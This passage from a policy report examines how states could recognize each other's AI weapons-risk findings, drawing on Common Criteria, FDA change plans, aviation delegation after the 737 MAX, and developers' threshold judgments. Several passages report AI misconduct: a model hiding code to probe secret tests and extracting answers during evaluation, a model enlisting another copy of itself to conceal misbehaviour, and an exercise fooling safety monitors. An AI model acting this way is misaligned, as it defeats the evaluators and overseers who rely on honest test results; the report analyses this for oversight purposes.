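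The calculation assumes that changes are evenly spaced, that each voids the whole finding, that every user moves to the new version immediately, and that A's testers start on release day with no other models waiting. Relaxing some of these assumptions helps B. With the actual gaps of 45, 39, 21 and 6 days, B would have a valid finding on the newest model for 24 of the 111 days, or 22 per cent, whereas the formula gives zero for even gaps with the same 28-day average. For the Fable line alone, coverage from June to November would be 61 per cent if nothing material changed between versions.

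Starting tests earlier also helps. The gap would disappear if A's testers had the final version 30 days before release. The White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has a voluntary access window of up to 30 days.

B could gain even more by deciding that most changes don't need a new assessment. If A can safely class three quarters of them as minor, a change that needs assessment comes only every 168 days, and coverage rises to 82 per cent. Halving the assessment time to 15 days would raise it only to 64 per cent. Sorting changes is therefore attractive to everyone involved, including testers, who would have fewer assessments to do.

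But the 82 per cent depends on the word "safely". Suppose that some of the changes classed as minor are actually material. B accepts a finding on day 30 of each 168-day cycle, and supposedly minor changes follow on days 42, 84 and 126. If each has a probability e of being material, the finding survives one such change with probability 1 − e, two with (1 − e)² and three with (1 − e)³. The share of time for which it really holds is then

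[12 + 42(1 − e) + 42(1 − e)² + 42(1 − e)³] / 168

| Share of "minor" changes that are really material | Coverage B thinks it has | Coverage B really has | Time B relies on a finding that no longer holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 82% | 0% |
| 1 in 10 | 82% | 68% | 14% |
| 1 in 5 | 82% | 56% | 26% |
| 1 in 2 | 82% | 29% | 53% |

If half of the classifications are wrong, B has the same real coverage as it would without sorting. It is also worse off in one respect, because a wrong classification leads it to think a finding still holds. Without sorting, B would know it had no valid finding and could warn its hospitals and network operators.

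The two kinds of error also have unequal consequences. Calling a harmless change material adds about 30 days of testing, but calling a dangerous change minor can leave B with a false finding for up to 126 days in this model, until the next change that everyone agrees is material.

So it matters a lot who classifies the changes. The developer understands a change best, but it loses sales if users have to wait for an assessment. A's institute has no sales to lose, but it can shorten its own queue by calling more changes minor. B has the strongest reason to be cautious but knows the least about the change. Thresholds fixed in advance would leave all three less room to classify changes in their own interest. OpenAI wants such thresholds for re-evaluation, but its blueprint doesn't propose specific ones.

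### How existing rules handle changes

Regulators in other fields have had to sort changes for years. Aviation authorities, for example, classify changes to aircraft designs as major or minor. Three sets of rules are particularly relevant to AI models.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer writes a Model Report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and gives the European Commission's AI Office access to it. The developer must update the report when the explanation may no longer hold.

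A Common Criteria certificate for version 1.0 of a product doesn't normally apply to version 1.0.1, according to *What happens when a certified product changes?* by the users' forum, CCUF. A procedure called assurance continuity can extend the certificate to the new version. The details below come from *Assurance Continuity* (2021) by CCDB, the arrangement's technical board. Sweden's certification body, CSEC, now follows a version dated February 2024, according to its own *Assurance Continuity* (2025).

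In the United States, makers of medical software that uses AI can use a "predetermined change control plan" to ask the FDA to approve changes in advance. The agency's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives guidance on these plans.

| | EU Code of Practice | Common Criteria | FDA change plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risk is materially weaker, for example after a change in capabilities, tools or use, an incident, or an advance in testing methods | Any change to the certified version | A software change that could significantly alter safety or effectiveness |
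| Who decides | The developer | The certification body, after reading the developer's analysis | The FDA approves a list of changes in advance, and the manufacturer then follows the plan |
| Evidence | An updated report based on a full risk assessment, or a justified comparison with a model already assessed | For a minor change, the developer's impact analysis and its own tests; for a major one, a new independent evaluation | A description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact |

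The EU's trigger suits AI best because it covers nearly everything that can void a finding, including better test methods. When a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the full risk assessment before releasing the change. In the running example, the developer would have to assess the April tools before users got them. If every developer did this well, the gap in the calculation would largely close.

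However, the developer decides whether a change reaches the trigger and carries out the assessment. The AI Office gets the updated report within five business days after the developer confirms it, so users may already have the tools by then. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report at once and the full update up to 15 business days later. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's capabilities and tools haven't changed.

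#### The clause on "similarly safe or safer" models

The Code reduces the work for a model that the developer judges "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must have completed the full assessment or been on the market before the EU published the safety chapter in July 2025. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenario and score no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase risk. The developer must also know of no difference in design, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably add material risk.

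This makes sense for families of models. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker imagines a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the developer shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it can reuse much of the work. Under the clause, a model like Sonnet 5.5, released six days after the more expensive Opus 5.5, might not need a second full assessment. If A's institute used a similar rule, it might class many releases as minor with little risk.

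The clause is riskier when a developer applies it to a model with different training or safeguards. Models with equal scores on quick benchmarks may still differ in ways that matter for weapons risk. The Code also drops the requirement for outside evaluators when a model qualifies, which removes the people most likely to notice such differences.

If the reference model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. At one material change every 42 days, it could make four more changes in that time. B would want a much shorter limit, perhaps 30 days, for any model in use on its territory.

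#### Letting an authority overrule the developer

Under the Common Criteria, the developer analyses how a change affects the certificate, but the certification body decides whether that effect is minor or major. For a minor change, the body adds the new version to the certificate's listing and publishes a report. A major change goes to an independent evaluator, who reuses whatever still applies from the earlier evaluation.

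CCEVS's *Assurance Continuity Maintenance Report*, from the American scheme, describes a setting that a developer added to a product that handles requests for digital certificates. The setting let customers accept requests signed by additional methods, but using it took the product out of its compliant mode. The developer rated the change as minor, and the scheme approved the report. The equivalent for an AI model would be a new switch that turns off the request classifier. The finding would remain accurate for users who left the switch alone, but B would be worried about the users who turned the classifier off.

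CCDB warns that no fixed method can identify every major change. A small alteration can have far-reaching effects, and a bug fix can be minor or major. Several minor changes can add up to a major one. Japan's scheme, run by IPA, therefore tells developers who make repeated minor changes to check the total change since the originally certified version, as well as the change since the previous version.

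AI models need the same rule. If a developer compares each version only with the previous one, each change may look small even though the October version is far more capable than the January one. The EU clause partly guards against this by requiring that the reference model either was fully assessed or predates the chapter.

The Common Criteria rules are also the only ones of the three written for recognition between states. They set minimum requirements for extending certificates that members will mutually recognize, so a member without laboratories can benefit from another member's decision about an update. This is close to what B wants, but the rules assume that authorities trust the developer to an appropriate degree and have a way to classify changes consistently, which does not yet exist for AI models.

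#### When the model stays the same

Better elicitation closely resembles a problem in computer security, where attackers can learn new methods while a product stays the same. The Common Criteria address this through re-assessment, in which the laboratory tests the unchanged product against new attacks. Re-assessment is separate from the procedure for extending a certificate after a minor change, which doesn't cover this problem.

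The weakness is that the rules leave the request to the certificate holder. A company that suspects its product would fail has little reason to ask. If it does ask and the product fails, the certificate stays valid if the company publishes the report, but the lower level of resistance must then become public. Otherwise, the certificate is archived as no longer valid.

The Code is stricter on this point, because a developer must update its report when test methods materially improve or new evidence suggests that the assessment was materially inaccurate. B should go further and ask that A's institute have the power to reopen a finding without the developer's consent, and a duty to retest models in use when it adopts a much better method. Otherwise B's only protection is the finding's expiry date, which may come months too late.

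#### Approving changes in advance

The FDA's plans avoid much of the delay by having changes reviewed in advance. Normally, a manufacturer must submit a new application before making a software change that could significantly alter safety or effectiveness, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a manufacturer with an approved plan can make the listed changes without a new application for each.

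Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan should contain the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Anything outside the plan still needs FDA review, according to StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*. The FDA examines particular changes under this approach, whereas in its precertification pilot it examined the company in general.

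A's institute could build such a plan into a model finding. In January it could test the model with code execution and database search switched on, which the developer doesn't intend to offer until April. The Code already tells developers to test with the tools they are planning or considering. If the model still gives no material help, the finding can cover the April version in advance. For the July change, the institute could set a minimum score that any new classifier must reach on a secret set of attacks. It could run that test itself, which would take a few days.

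The October version is harder to approve in advance. A medical device has a defined purpose, which limits what a software change is likely to do, but nobody can list in January all the abilities a general-purpose model may acquire from further training in October. A plan could allow training for a narrow purpose, such as better translation, with quick checks afterwards for unexpected gains in biology or hacking. It shouldn't approve training meant to make the model more capable in general.

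### What B learns on the day of an update

If B recognizes model findings and A has approved nothing in advance, B's acceptance ends when the developer switches on the tools in April. B will at least know this if someone reports the change. It could then require the developer to keep offering the January configuration in B until A finishes its work. This is more practical for business customers who choose a specific version than for a chat product that the developer updates everywhere at once.

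B will therefore be tempted to allow the new version provisionally. With 29 per cent coverage, provisional permission would apply the other 71 per cent of the time, and developers would soon treat it as the normal way into the market. Recognition of findings can keep up with updates only if A tests them before release, approves some in advance or sorts them reliably.

If B recognizes the developer's certified process, its acceptance extends to the new tools as soon as the update is released. If the procedure required a full assessment and the developer did it well, B has reasonable protection without delay. But if the developer wrongly classed the tools as a minor change, the product keeps its name, the certificate stays valid, and nobody tells B. An auditor who comes once a year may arrive eleven months later and examine a different set of changes, so B may never learn that a dangerous change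 occurred.

System equivalence has the same weakness, and it also puts A's government between B and the developer. A's regulator might examine the tools and allow them, or it might not hear about them. In both cases B's acceptance continues, and B learns of the change only if A tells it.

Under the EU's rules, an outside government might see little of what developers report. Developers give their reports to the AI Office and publish summaries where these are needed to reduce risks. They don't have to publish even a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A government outside the EU that accepted European oversight could therefore have no information about the versions that the developer had excused from outside evaluation.

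Process and system recognition keep up with updates in a legal sense, because B accepts each new version on the day it appears. But they don't make the assessment itself any faster, so B may accept a version before anyone has tested it properly.

B could reduce this weakness by requiring direct notice of every change to a model's weights, tools, memory or safeguards, even those classed as minor. Each notice would give the date, the change, who classified it and why. Developers could produce most of this easily, since the Code already requires a log of changes in each updated report. B couldn't test every change, but it could pick a few "minor" ones at random and ask A's institute to test them fully. Over time, the results would let B estimate how often changes are wrongly classed as minor, and its real coverage depends on that rate.

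## How far recognition can rest on developers' own tests

Most of the evidence behind a recognition agreement would come from the developer, which has the model first and runs most of the tests. Self-assessment isn't a defect in itself, because no government could repeat all of that work. But a state that recognizes another's oversight needs to know how much of what it accepts is the developer's own judgment, and some forms of recognition make that hard to tell.

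Recognition rests most clearly on developers' own tests when it covers a certified process. State B accepts the certificate knowing that the developer tests its own model and judges the result.

A model finding can hide how much it relies on the developer's own tests. Suppose A's institute has five weeks with the January version. It reruns some of the developer's biology tests, takes the chemistry scores from the developer's report, and relies on the developer's description of the request classifier. If it issues a single conclusion under its own name, B may think that government testers did all the testing. A could prevent this by marking each result in the finding as the developer's own, the developer's but repeated by the institute, or the institute's own.

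Under system equivalence, B may never see a finding. For example, developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice assess their own models, so a state that accepted European oversight would also be accepting many of those self-assessments.

Civil aviation has relied on manufacturers' judgments for decades, and the United States and the EU recognize each other's approvals, which build on those judgments. No other field offers as much evidence on how such an arrangement works and can fail.

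### How aviation regulators delegate

The law lets the FAA, the US aviation regulator, delegate examinations, tests and inspections to qualified private people. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, a manufacturer runs a unit of its own employees who approve documents and make findings of compliance on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people when an international team examined it, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Most aviation authorities delegate in some form because it gives them expertise they couldn't employ themselves.

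The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves a manufacturer's design organization. Under Part 21 of the EU's aviation rules, an approved organization can classify its own design changes as minor or major and approve the minor ones itself, using procedures EASA has agreed to. A minor change has no appreciable effect on such things as weight, strength and reliability. This arrangement is close to a certified process for an AI developer, with the important difference that EASA still decides on most major changes itself.

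The US–EU aviation agreement adds recognition between states. Under FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, each authority must treat the other's certification as if it had been made under its own law. Each also recognizes the other's whole certification system, expressly including the American system of designees and the European system of design organizations. When EASA accepts an American approval, it may therefore be accepting a finding by a Boeing employee.

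The second authority's involvement depends on the type of approval. According to the training company Sassofia (2026), some approvals, such as those for minor repairs, need no application to the second authority. In streamlined validation, the second authority issues its own certificate without a technical review. For the remaining projects, it carries out a technical review whose extent depends on the risk. EASA (2019) gave a maximum of 15 working days for the streamlined route, counted from receipt of the complete file, and a 90-day timeline for the technical route.

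EASA's *Large Aeroplanes Safety Emphasis Items list* names the subjects that rule out the streamlined route for large aircraft that the FAA has certified. Additions to the list include the use of multicore processors. A manufacturer can't avoid the European review by persuading the FAA that a change involving one of these subjects is routine.

The two authorities also check each other's work afterwards. Each samples the approvals that went through the streamlined route and can ask for the full application. Each must tell the other about significant changes in its system, including changes in what it delegates and to whom. However, a sample shouldn't reopen a certificate unless it reveals an unsafe condition or a breach of environmental rules.

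The agreement is also meant to save work, and the authorities measure whether it does. They record how many projects they receive, how long approval takes and, for the more complex projects, how many hours the second authority spends. These measures don't include faults found later in approved designs. A and B would need to count such faults, because otherwise officials could report steady progress by checking designs less and less.

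### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. The MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving a control surface on the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. During flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds to correct how the aircraft behaved near a stall.

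Boeing didn't revise its safety assessment of MCAS for low speeds because it considered high speed the critical case. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the software beyond Revision C of its requirements, but the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing also assumed pilots would correct the aircraft's trim each time MCAS activated by mistake.

A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. MCAS had activated on both flights, and the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The crashes killed 346 people, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*.

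The FAA then asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had certified the flight controls. They found that the FAA had initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40 per cent of the project's certification plans, and more as the project went on. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents related to MCAS but later delegated that too.

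The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. The office had to make the findings that the FAA had not delegated to Boeing, supervise Boeing's unit of 1,500, and cover all of Boeing's other aircraft. Boeing's documents described MCAS in fragments, and its hazard analysis arrived too late for the FAA to influence the design. The reviewers believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

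They also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. These employees had to try to solve problems inside the unit before taking them to FAA engineers, and they had to give the unit a summary of any conversation with the FAA.

The reviewers wrote that the extent of delegation doesn't in itself compromise safety if the FAA is involved enough. The FAA's mistake was to delegate a subject before it understood it. Something similar could easily happen with the April tools in the running example. The developer could call them a small extension of existing features, giving A's regulator no reason to look closely, and nobody outside the company would learn that the model can now work unattended for hours.

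The reviewers also concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the procedure for changed products, which worked for separate changes but didn't deal adequately with their cumulative effects. They warned that "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety". Likewise, passing a compliance audit doesn't necessarily mean that an AI developer's work is safe.

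During its own work on the aircraft, EASA recommended that Boeing include its analysis of single and combined failures in the certification file, but Boeing kept the analysis as an internal document. An accepting state can ask for the right evidence and still not get it if the agreement gives it no power to require it.

### What the authorities changed

EASA suspended MAX flights on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. It then did its own design review and test flights instead of accepting the FAA's decision that the corrected aircraft was safe. It cleared the MAX in January 2021, about two months after the FAA, and barred pilots from using the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. EASA could do this because it had its own engineers and test pilots. B has nobody who could do the same when it loses confidence in A, so its agreement should name another institute that would.

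In December 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. For large passenger aircraft, the FAA may no longer delegate findings of compliance until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react. The FAA must also approve the individual employees who act for it, and manufacturers face penalties for interfering with them.

The US–EU agreement survived the MAX crashes, and each side still recognizes the other's delegation. The current text took effect in November 2023 and was amended in June 2025, according to FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*. ISHN reported that in September 2017, before the crashes, the authorities signed a revision that allowed more acceptance "without technical involvement" by the second authority. Sassofia, a training company, describes EASA's attitude to the FAA since the crashes as "trust but verify".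 A company blog is weak evidence of policy, but the description fits what EASA did with the MAX.

A and B could copy the list of subjects that always get a second review. For AI, the list might include the first release with a new kind of tool, any loosening of a biology classifier, and any large gain in hacking ability. A's regulator would have to assess these itself, even if the developer considered the change minor. The regulator would need enough qualified staff to do this, so B should also ask how many it has for each developer it oversees.

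### How developers judge weapons thresholds now

AI developers currently have more freedom than Boeing had, since they often both write the standard and judge whether they meet it. Anthropic (2026) published a summary of its judgments on Claude Opus 5.5. Its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons.

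Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and applies matching safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests. It does this as a precaution and hasn't demonstrated that the model has them. In its summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes the CB-1 threshold.

Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 doesn't reach the CB-2 threshold. Experts who probed the model found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on abstracts, and made errors that users without the relevant expertise didn't notice. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't replace scarce human experts. These reasons are sensible, but someone has to judge how weak a model must be to fall below the threshold, and another team could judge differently.

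Anthropic also used its judgment on Opus 5.5 to support its judgments on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. It reasoned that Sonnet is less capable than Opus on most tests, so the same conclusion applies. It then cited both models, along with Mythos 5.1, when it judged that Haiku was below CB-2. For Haiku, it ran only automated tests on weapons, without expert probing. Sonnet and Haiku have narrower biology safeguards than Opus. Reusing earlier judgments saves a lot of work and is probably right for weaker models, but an error about Opus would weaken the case for all three.

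The wording of the threshold matters as much as the tests. In June 2026, Anthropic called its conclusion that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a policy-tracking service, records that Anthropic had reworded CB-2 shortly before this judgment. The earlier description concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one concerns whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification. Even if it was, a government that applied the earlier description to the same evidence might have decided that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold.

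OpenAI uses a level called "High" for biological and chemical risk. In July 2025 it began treating ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer, as High in biology. This was a precaution, as OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It later gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same classification.

To their credit, both companies therefore chose the stricter classification when they were unsure. B can trust such decisions more than reassuring ones because a stricter classification burdens the company. But B still can't tell from a precautionary label how much the model would help an attacker.

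The labels aren't comparable either. Anthropic's definition below comes from its own summary, and the other companies' definitions come from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

| Developer and level | Who would get what help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Someone with a basic technical background, significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | Not stated in the summary |
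| OpenAI, High | Someone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Attackers with low to medium resources, enough help to add to expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI |
| Microsoft, High | A medium-skilled person with a known threat, or an expert with a new one | Not stated in the definition |

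What a new model is compared with matters because attackers now have other AI models as well as the internet. A model could add a lot to the tools attackers had in 2021 but almost nothing to those they have in 2026. If A's institute only repeated each developer's label, B would receive "High" for one company's model and "CB-1" for another's and couldn't rank them.

Outsiders have checked only part of this. In its summary of Opus 5.5, Anthropic says METR's testing is consistent with its own view on automated AI research, but it names no outside body that confirmed its weapons judgments. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, knew of no automated CB-2 test that Anthropic had introduced since May. It asks for third-party evaluations and independent risk assessments. Reviewing a company's published evidence is useful, but it can't reveal a test that the company ran badly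 or left out.

### What one scoring choice can do

Outside testers also have to make judgments that can greatly change a result. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that measured the model's time horizon on software tasks, not its weapons risk. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In some tasks, it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another task, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score these attempts.

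| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model and its answers are the same. METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement. If A had reported only "11.3 hours", B would not have known how much the figure depended on the scoring rule.

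This choice would be even harder in a cyberattack test. A model that breaks into the scoring system hasn't completed the task, but it has shown that it can break into a computer system, which is the ability being tested. A's institute should therefore report such attempts separately and state how counting them would change the score.

The evaluation also shows how developer data can enter an outside finding. METR concluded that the model didn't reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Because its own measurement was so uncertain, METR relied partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. METR states this openly, but a government institute that did the same in a classified report might be less clear about it when telling B the result.

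OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, and that both sides understood the review to be about confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". B should ask who could have stopped the publication of any outside report.

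### The chance of missing a danger

Even a good testing team will sometimes miss something, and frequent releases give it more opportunities to do so. The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that for each release there is a 2 per cent chance that the model has a dangerous capability and the developer misses it. If the developer makes 12 releases and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one is

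1 − 0.98¹² = 0.215

or about 22 per cent. Now suppose that A's institute retests every release and catches 70 per cent of what the developer missed. The chance of an undetected danger falls to 0.6 per cent per release, and over 12 releases to

1 − 0.994¹² = 0.070

or about 7 per cent. An imperfect retest therefore removes about two thirds of the risk.

But the 70 per cent depends on the institute noticing things that the developer didn't. If it uses the developer's questions, prompts and setup guide, it will tend to miss the same dangers. If half of the developer's misses come from a blind spot that the institute shares, the retest can catch only 70 per cent of the other half, or 35 per cent of all misses. The chance of at least one undetected danger in 12 releases is then about 15 per cent. If the institute shares every blind spot, the chance stays at 22 per cent however many hours the institute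 works.

This conflicts with the drive for common methods. B wants A's results in a form it can compare, which shared test profiles help provide. But if every institute runs only the shared tests, they will all miss the same dangers. A sensible compromise would be for each institute to use shared tests for comparison and set aside part of its time for methods it doesn't discuss with the developer beforehand.

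Misses are also probably not independent across releases, because a gap in the developer's procedure recurs each time. In the extreme case, where the developer misses either all 12 or none, the chance of any miss falls to 2 per cent, but a miss affects every release. The expected number of missed releases is 0.24 whether or not misses are independent, and the retest cuts that to 0.07 either way if it catches 70 per cent of misses.

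If A's institute could retest only four of the 12 releases, the retests themselves would modestly reduce the chance of an undetected danger, from 22 per cent to about 17 per cent. The reduction could be larger if the developer doesn't know in advance which releases the institute will choose.

### The developers' case

Developers have good arguments for doing most of the testing. They can test a model during training, months before a government sees it, and with every safeguard removed. They know what went into it and where it might be unexpectedly strong. If a test reveals a problem, they can change the model and retest it the same day, while A's institute might need weeks to arrange access.

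Developers can also watch how the model behaves in daily use inside the company. OpenAI gave METR information about incidents found by its internal monitoring, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported these incidents. An outside team with a few weeks of access might never have seen them.

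Even critics accept much of this. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the American advocacy group ARI grants that the companies have the deep technical expertise. But ARI wants government to set the standards, because a company that benefits from weak oversight shouldn't write the rules that bind it. It also claims that the three leading developers have all retreated from their safety promises or found ways round them over the past two years. ARI is campaigning for legislation, so its summary is partisan, but the rewording of CB-2 shows how easily a company can revise its own standard.

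Developers' expertise, then, is a reason for B to use their tests as evidence, but not to let them decide what counts as enough testing. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that government-approved private verifiers could eventually check whether a developer follows its safety framework, but only the government would judge whether the framework is adequate. At first, government examiners would do everything. Later, the developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another.

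Under this plan the government would also keep doing some of the examinations in every field, so that its staff could still reproduce and judge the verifiers' work. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had too few experienced engineers to do that. Permanent testing by government staff is expensive, but without it A could eventually become unable to tell whether the results it passes to B are any good.

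### Outside evaluators, visiting and embedded

The EU's Code of Practice already requires developers of the most capable models to have qualified independent evaluators test them, in addition to the developers' own testing. There are two exceptions. "Similarly safe or safer" models are exempt, and so is a developer that searched early enough and found nobody suitable, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

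The second exception is realistic, because few organizations can test for weapons risk and protect the results. But it also gives developers a reason to offer unattractive terms, since they may then find no evaluator willing to do the work. The developer also still appoints the evaluator. B should ask whether outside evaluators tested the particular version, who chose them, and whether the developer used either exception. If the developer used one, A's institute should do the outside test itself before B accepts anything.

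Later models may show less bad behaviour because developers have improved them, or because the models have learned to avoid detection. METR says in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that ordinary testing before release can't distinguish these possibilities, and that outsiders, such as visiting evaluators, would need deep access to the company's internal systems to do so.

Embedded evaluators might get that access. They would work inside the company for long periods and could watch the testing as it happens. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to having them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

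An exercise in METR's June progress report (METR, 2026) suggests what such access could reveal. A METR researcher, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR added that monitoring the researcher's notes would have exposed the attempt almost at once, so a current model would find it very hard to do the same. Either fact would be difficult to learn by sending questions to a finished product.

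Embedded evaluators would help B most with the parts of self-assessment it couldn't otherwise see, such as which tests the developer dropped or how a manager responded to a worrying result. However, people who spend months inside a company may come to depend on its goodwill, and the company may pay them. The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA also had deep access, yet they faced pressure and obstacles when they needed to speak to the regulator. B should give weight to embedded evaluators only if they can take a concern directly to A's regulator without asking the company first, and the company can't remove them for doing so.

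## How closely states must examine each other, and what secrecy allows

An embedded evaluator's warning to A's regulator helps B only if A passes it on. B also relies on A to share most evidence about a model's weapons risk, so before signing anything, B has to agree with A on what it may see.

### What B needs to see under each option

| | Before signing | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Model finding | The test records, including failed attempts and abandoned tests, and access to the tested version so that B can rerun a sample | The same for each new finding, plus notice of changes to the model and of any misuse |
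| Certified process | The audit standard, the auditor's full report and working notes, and the records of several release decisions | Each year's full report, prompt news of serious faults, and the right to sit in on an audit |
| System equivalence | The laws, the regulator's staff and budget, several complete case files, and the testers at work | News of changes in law, staff or budget, a sample of new cases, and a fresh assessment at fixed intervals |

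B should choose the samples itself, because a developer that picks which release decisions to show will pick the ones it handled well, and a regulator will do the same with its cases. B should ask for at least one case in which A's regulator examined a worrying model and took no action, because a timid regulator is easiest to recognize in such a case.

When B assesses a finding, the raw test records are more useful to it than the summary. B's few specialists can use them to check whether the testers gave up early or scored a half-useful answer as a refusal, without repeating the tests.

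The more models an agreement covers, the more closely B has to look before signing it. If B relies on a mistaken finding, it is wrong about one version of a model until the finding expires. If B is wrong about A's whole system, it accepts every dangerous model that A's regulator lets through until somebody revises the judgment. The EU's decisions on American privacy law suggest that governments are slow to make such revisions. Evidence about a whole system also takes longer to gather. An expert can read a finding in a few days, but B's officials have to spend time with the staff of A's regulator to learn whether it stands up to developers.

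### Twenty-one years to share factory inspections

The United States and the EU have examined each other in this way for medicines. Regulators inspect factories for "good manufacturing practice", the rules on matters such as cleanliness, testing and record-keeping. In 1998 the two sides signed a mutual recognition agreement with an annex on relying on each other's inspections. They never fully implemented it, according to EMA (2026), the EU's medicines agency.

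In February 1999, nearly three months into the transition period, the FDA still had no comprehensive plan for assessing the member states' inspectorates and couldn't update its cost estimate, as Congress's auditors found in GAO's *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999). A trade article, *USA and EU adopt Mutual Recognition Agreement*, attributes the difficulties to the two very different legal systems. Both explanations are plausible, but B could more easily avoid the first problem, that the FDA had agreed to judge a whole set of foreign authorities before working out how.

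A 2012 US law let the FDA recognize inspections by foreign authorities that it found capable of meeting US requirements, according to FDA's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)*. FDAnews' *U.S., E.U. Agree on Mutual Recognition of Drug Manufacturing Inspections* (2017) reports that negotiators then spent almost three years on a new version of the US-EU annex. Parts of it took effect in March 2017. Under the EU's published text, the EU carries out an "equivalence assessment" and the United States a "capability assessment". Each side therefore applies its own legal test, which gets around some of the differences between their legal systems.

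The FDA assessed each EU member state's inspectorate separately, and its staff observed audits in member states, according to Pink Sheet's *EU, US Finally Agree On Mutual Recognition Of GMP Inspections*. The agreement required the EU to finish assessing the FDA by 1 July 2017 and the FDA to assess at least eight member states by 1 November, according to JD Supra. A joint committee kept the list of recognized authorities and discussed disagreements.

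Both sides met their deadlines. In June the European Commission confirmed that the FDA could inspect at a level equivalent to the EU's. On 1 November the FDA recognized the authorities of Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, according to EMA's *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase* (2017). The EU then stopped routine inspections in the United States, and the FDA stopped them in those eight countries. The other 20 member states had qualified by July 2019, 21 years after the first annex.

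The agreement covers only factory inspections, so each side still decides which medicines to approve. It excludes factories that make products from human blood, plasma, tissues or organs, as well as those that make veterinary immunological products such as vaccines. According to *Why does the FDA inspect in EU despite the MRA?*, it also excludes advanced therapies and medicines still in trials, and a party may decline to accept an inspection in specific circumstances.

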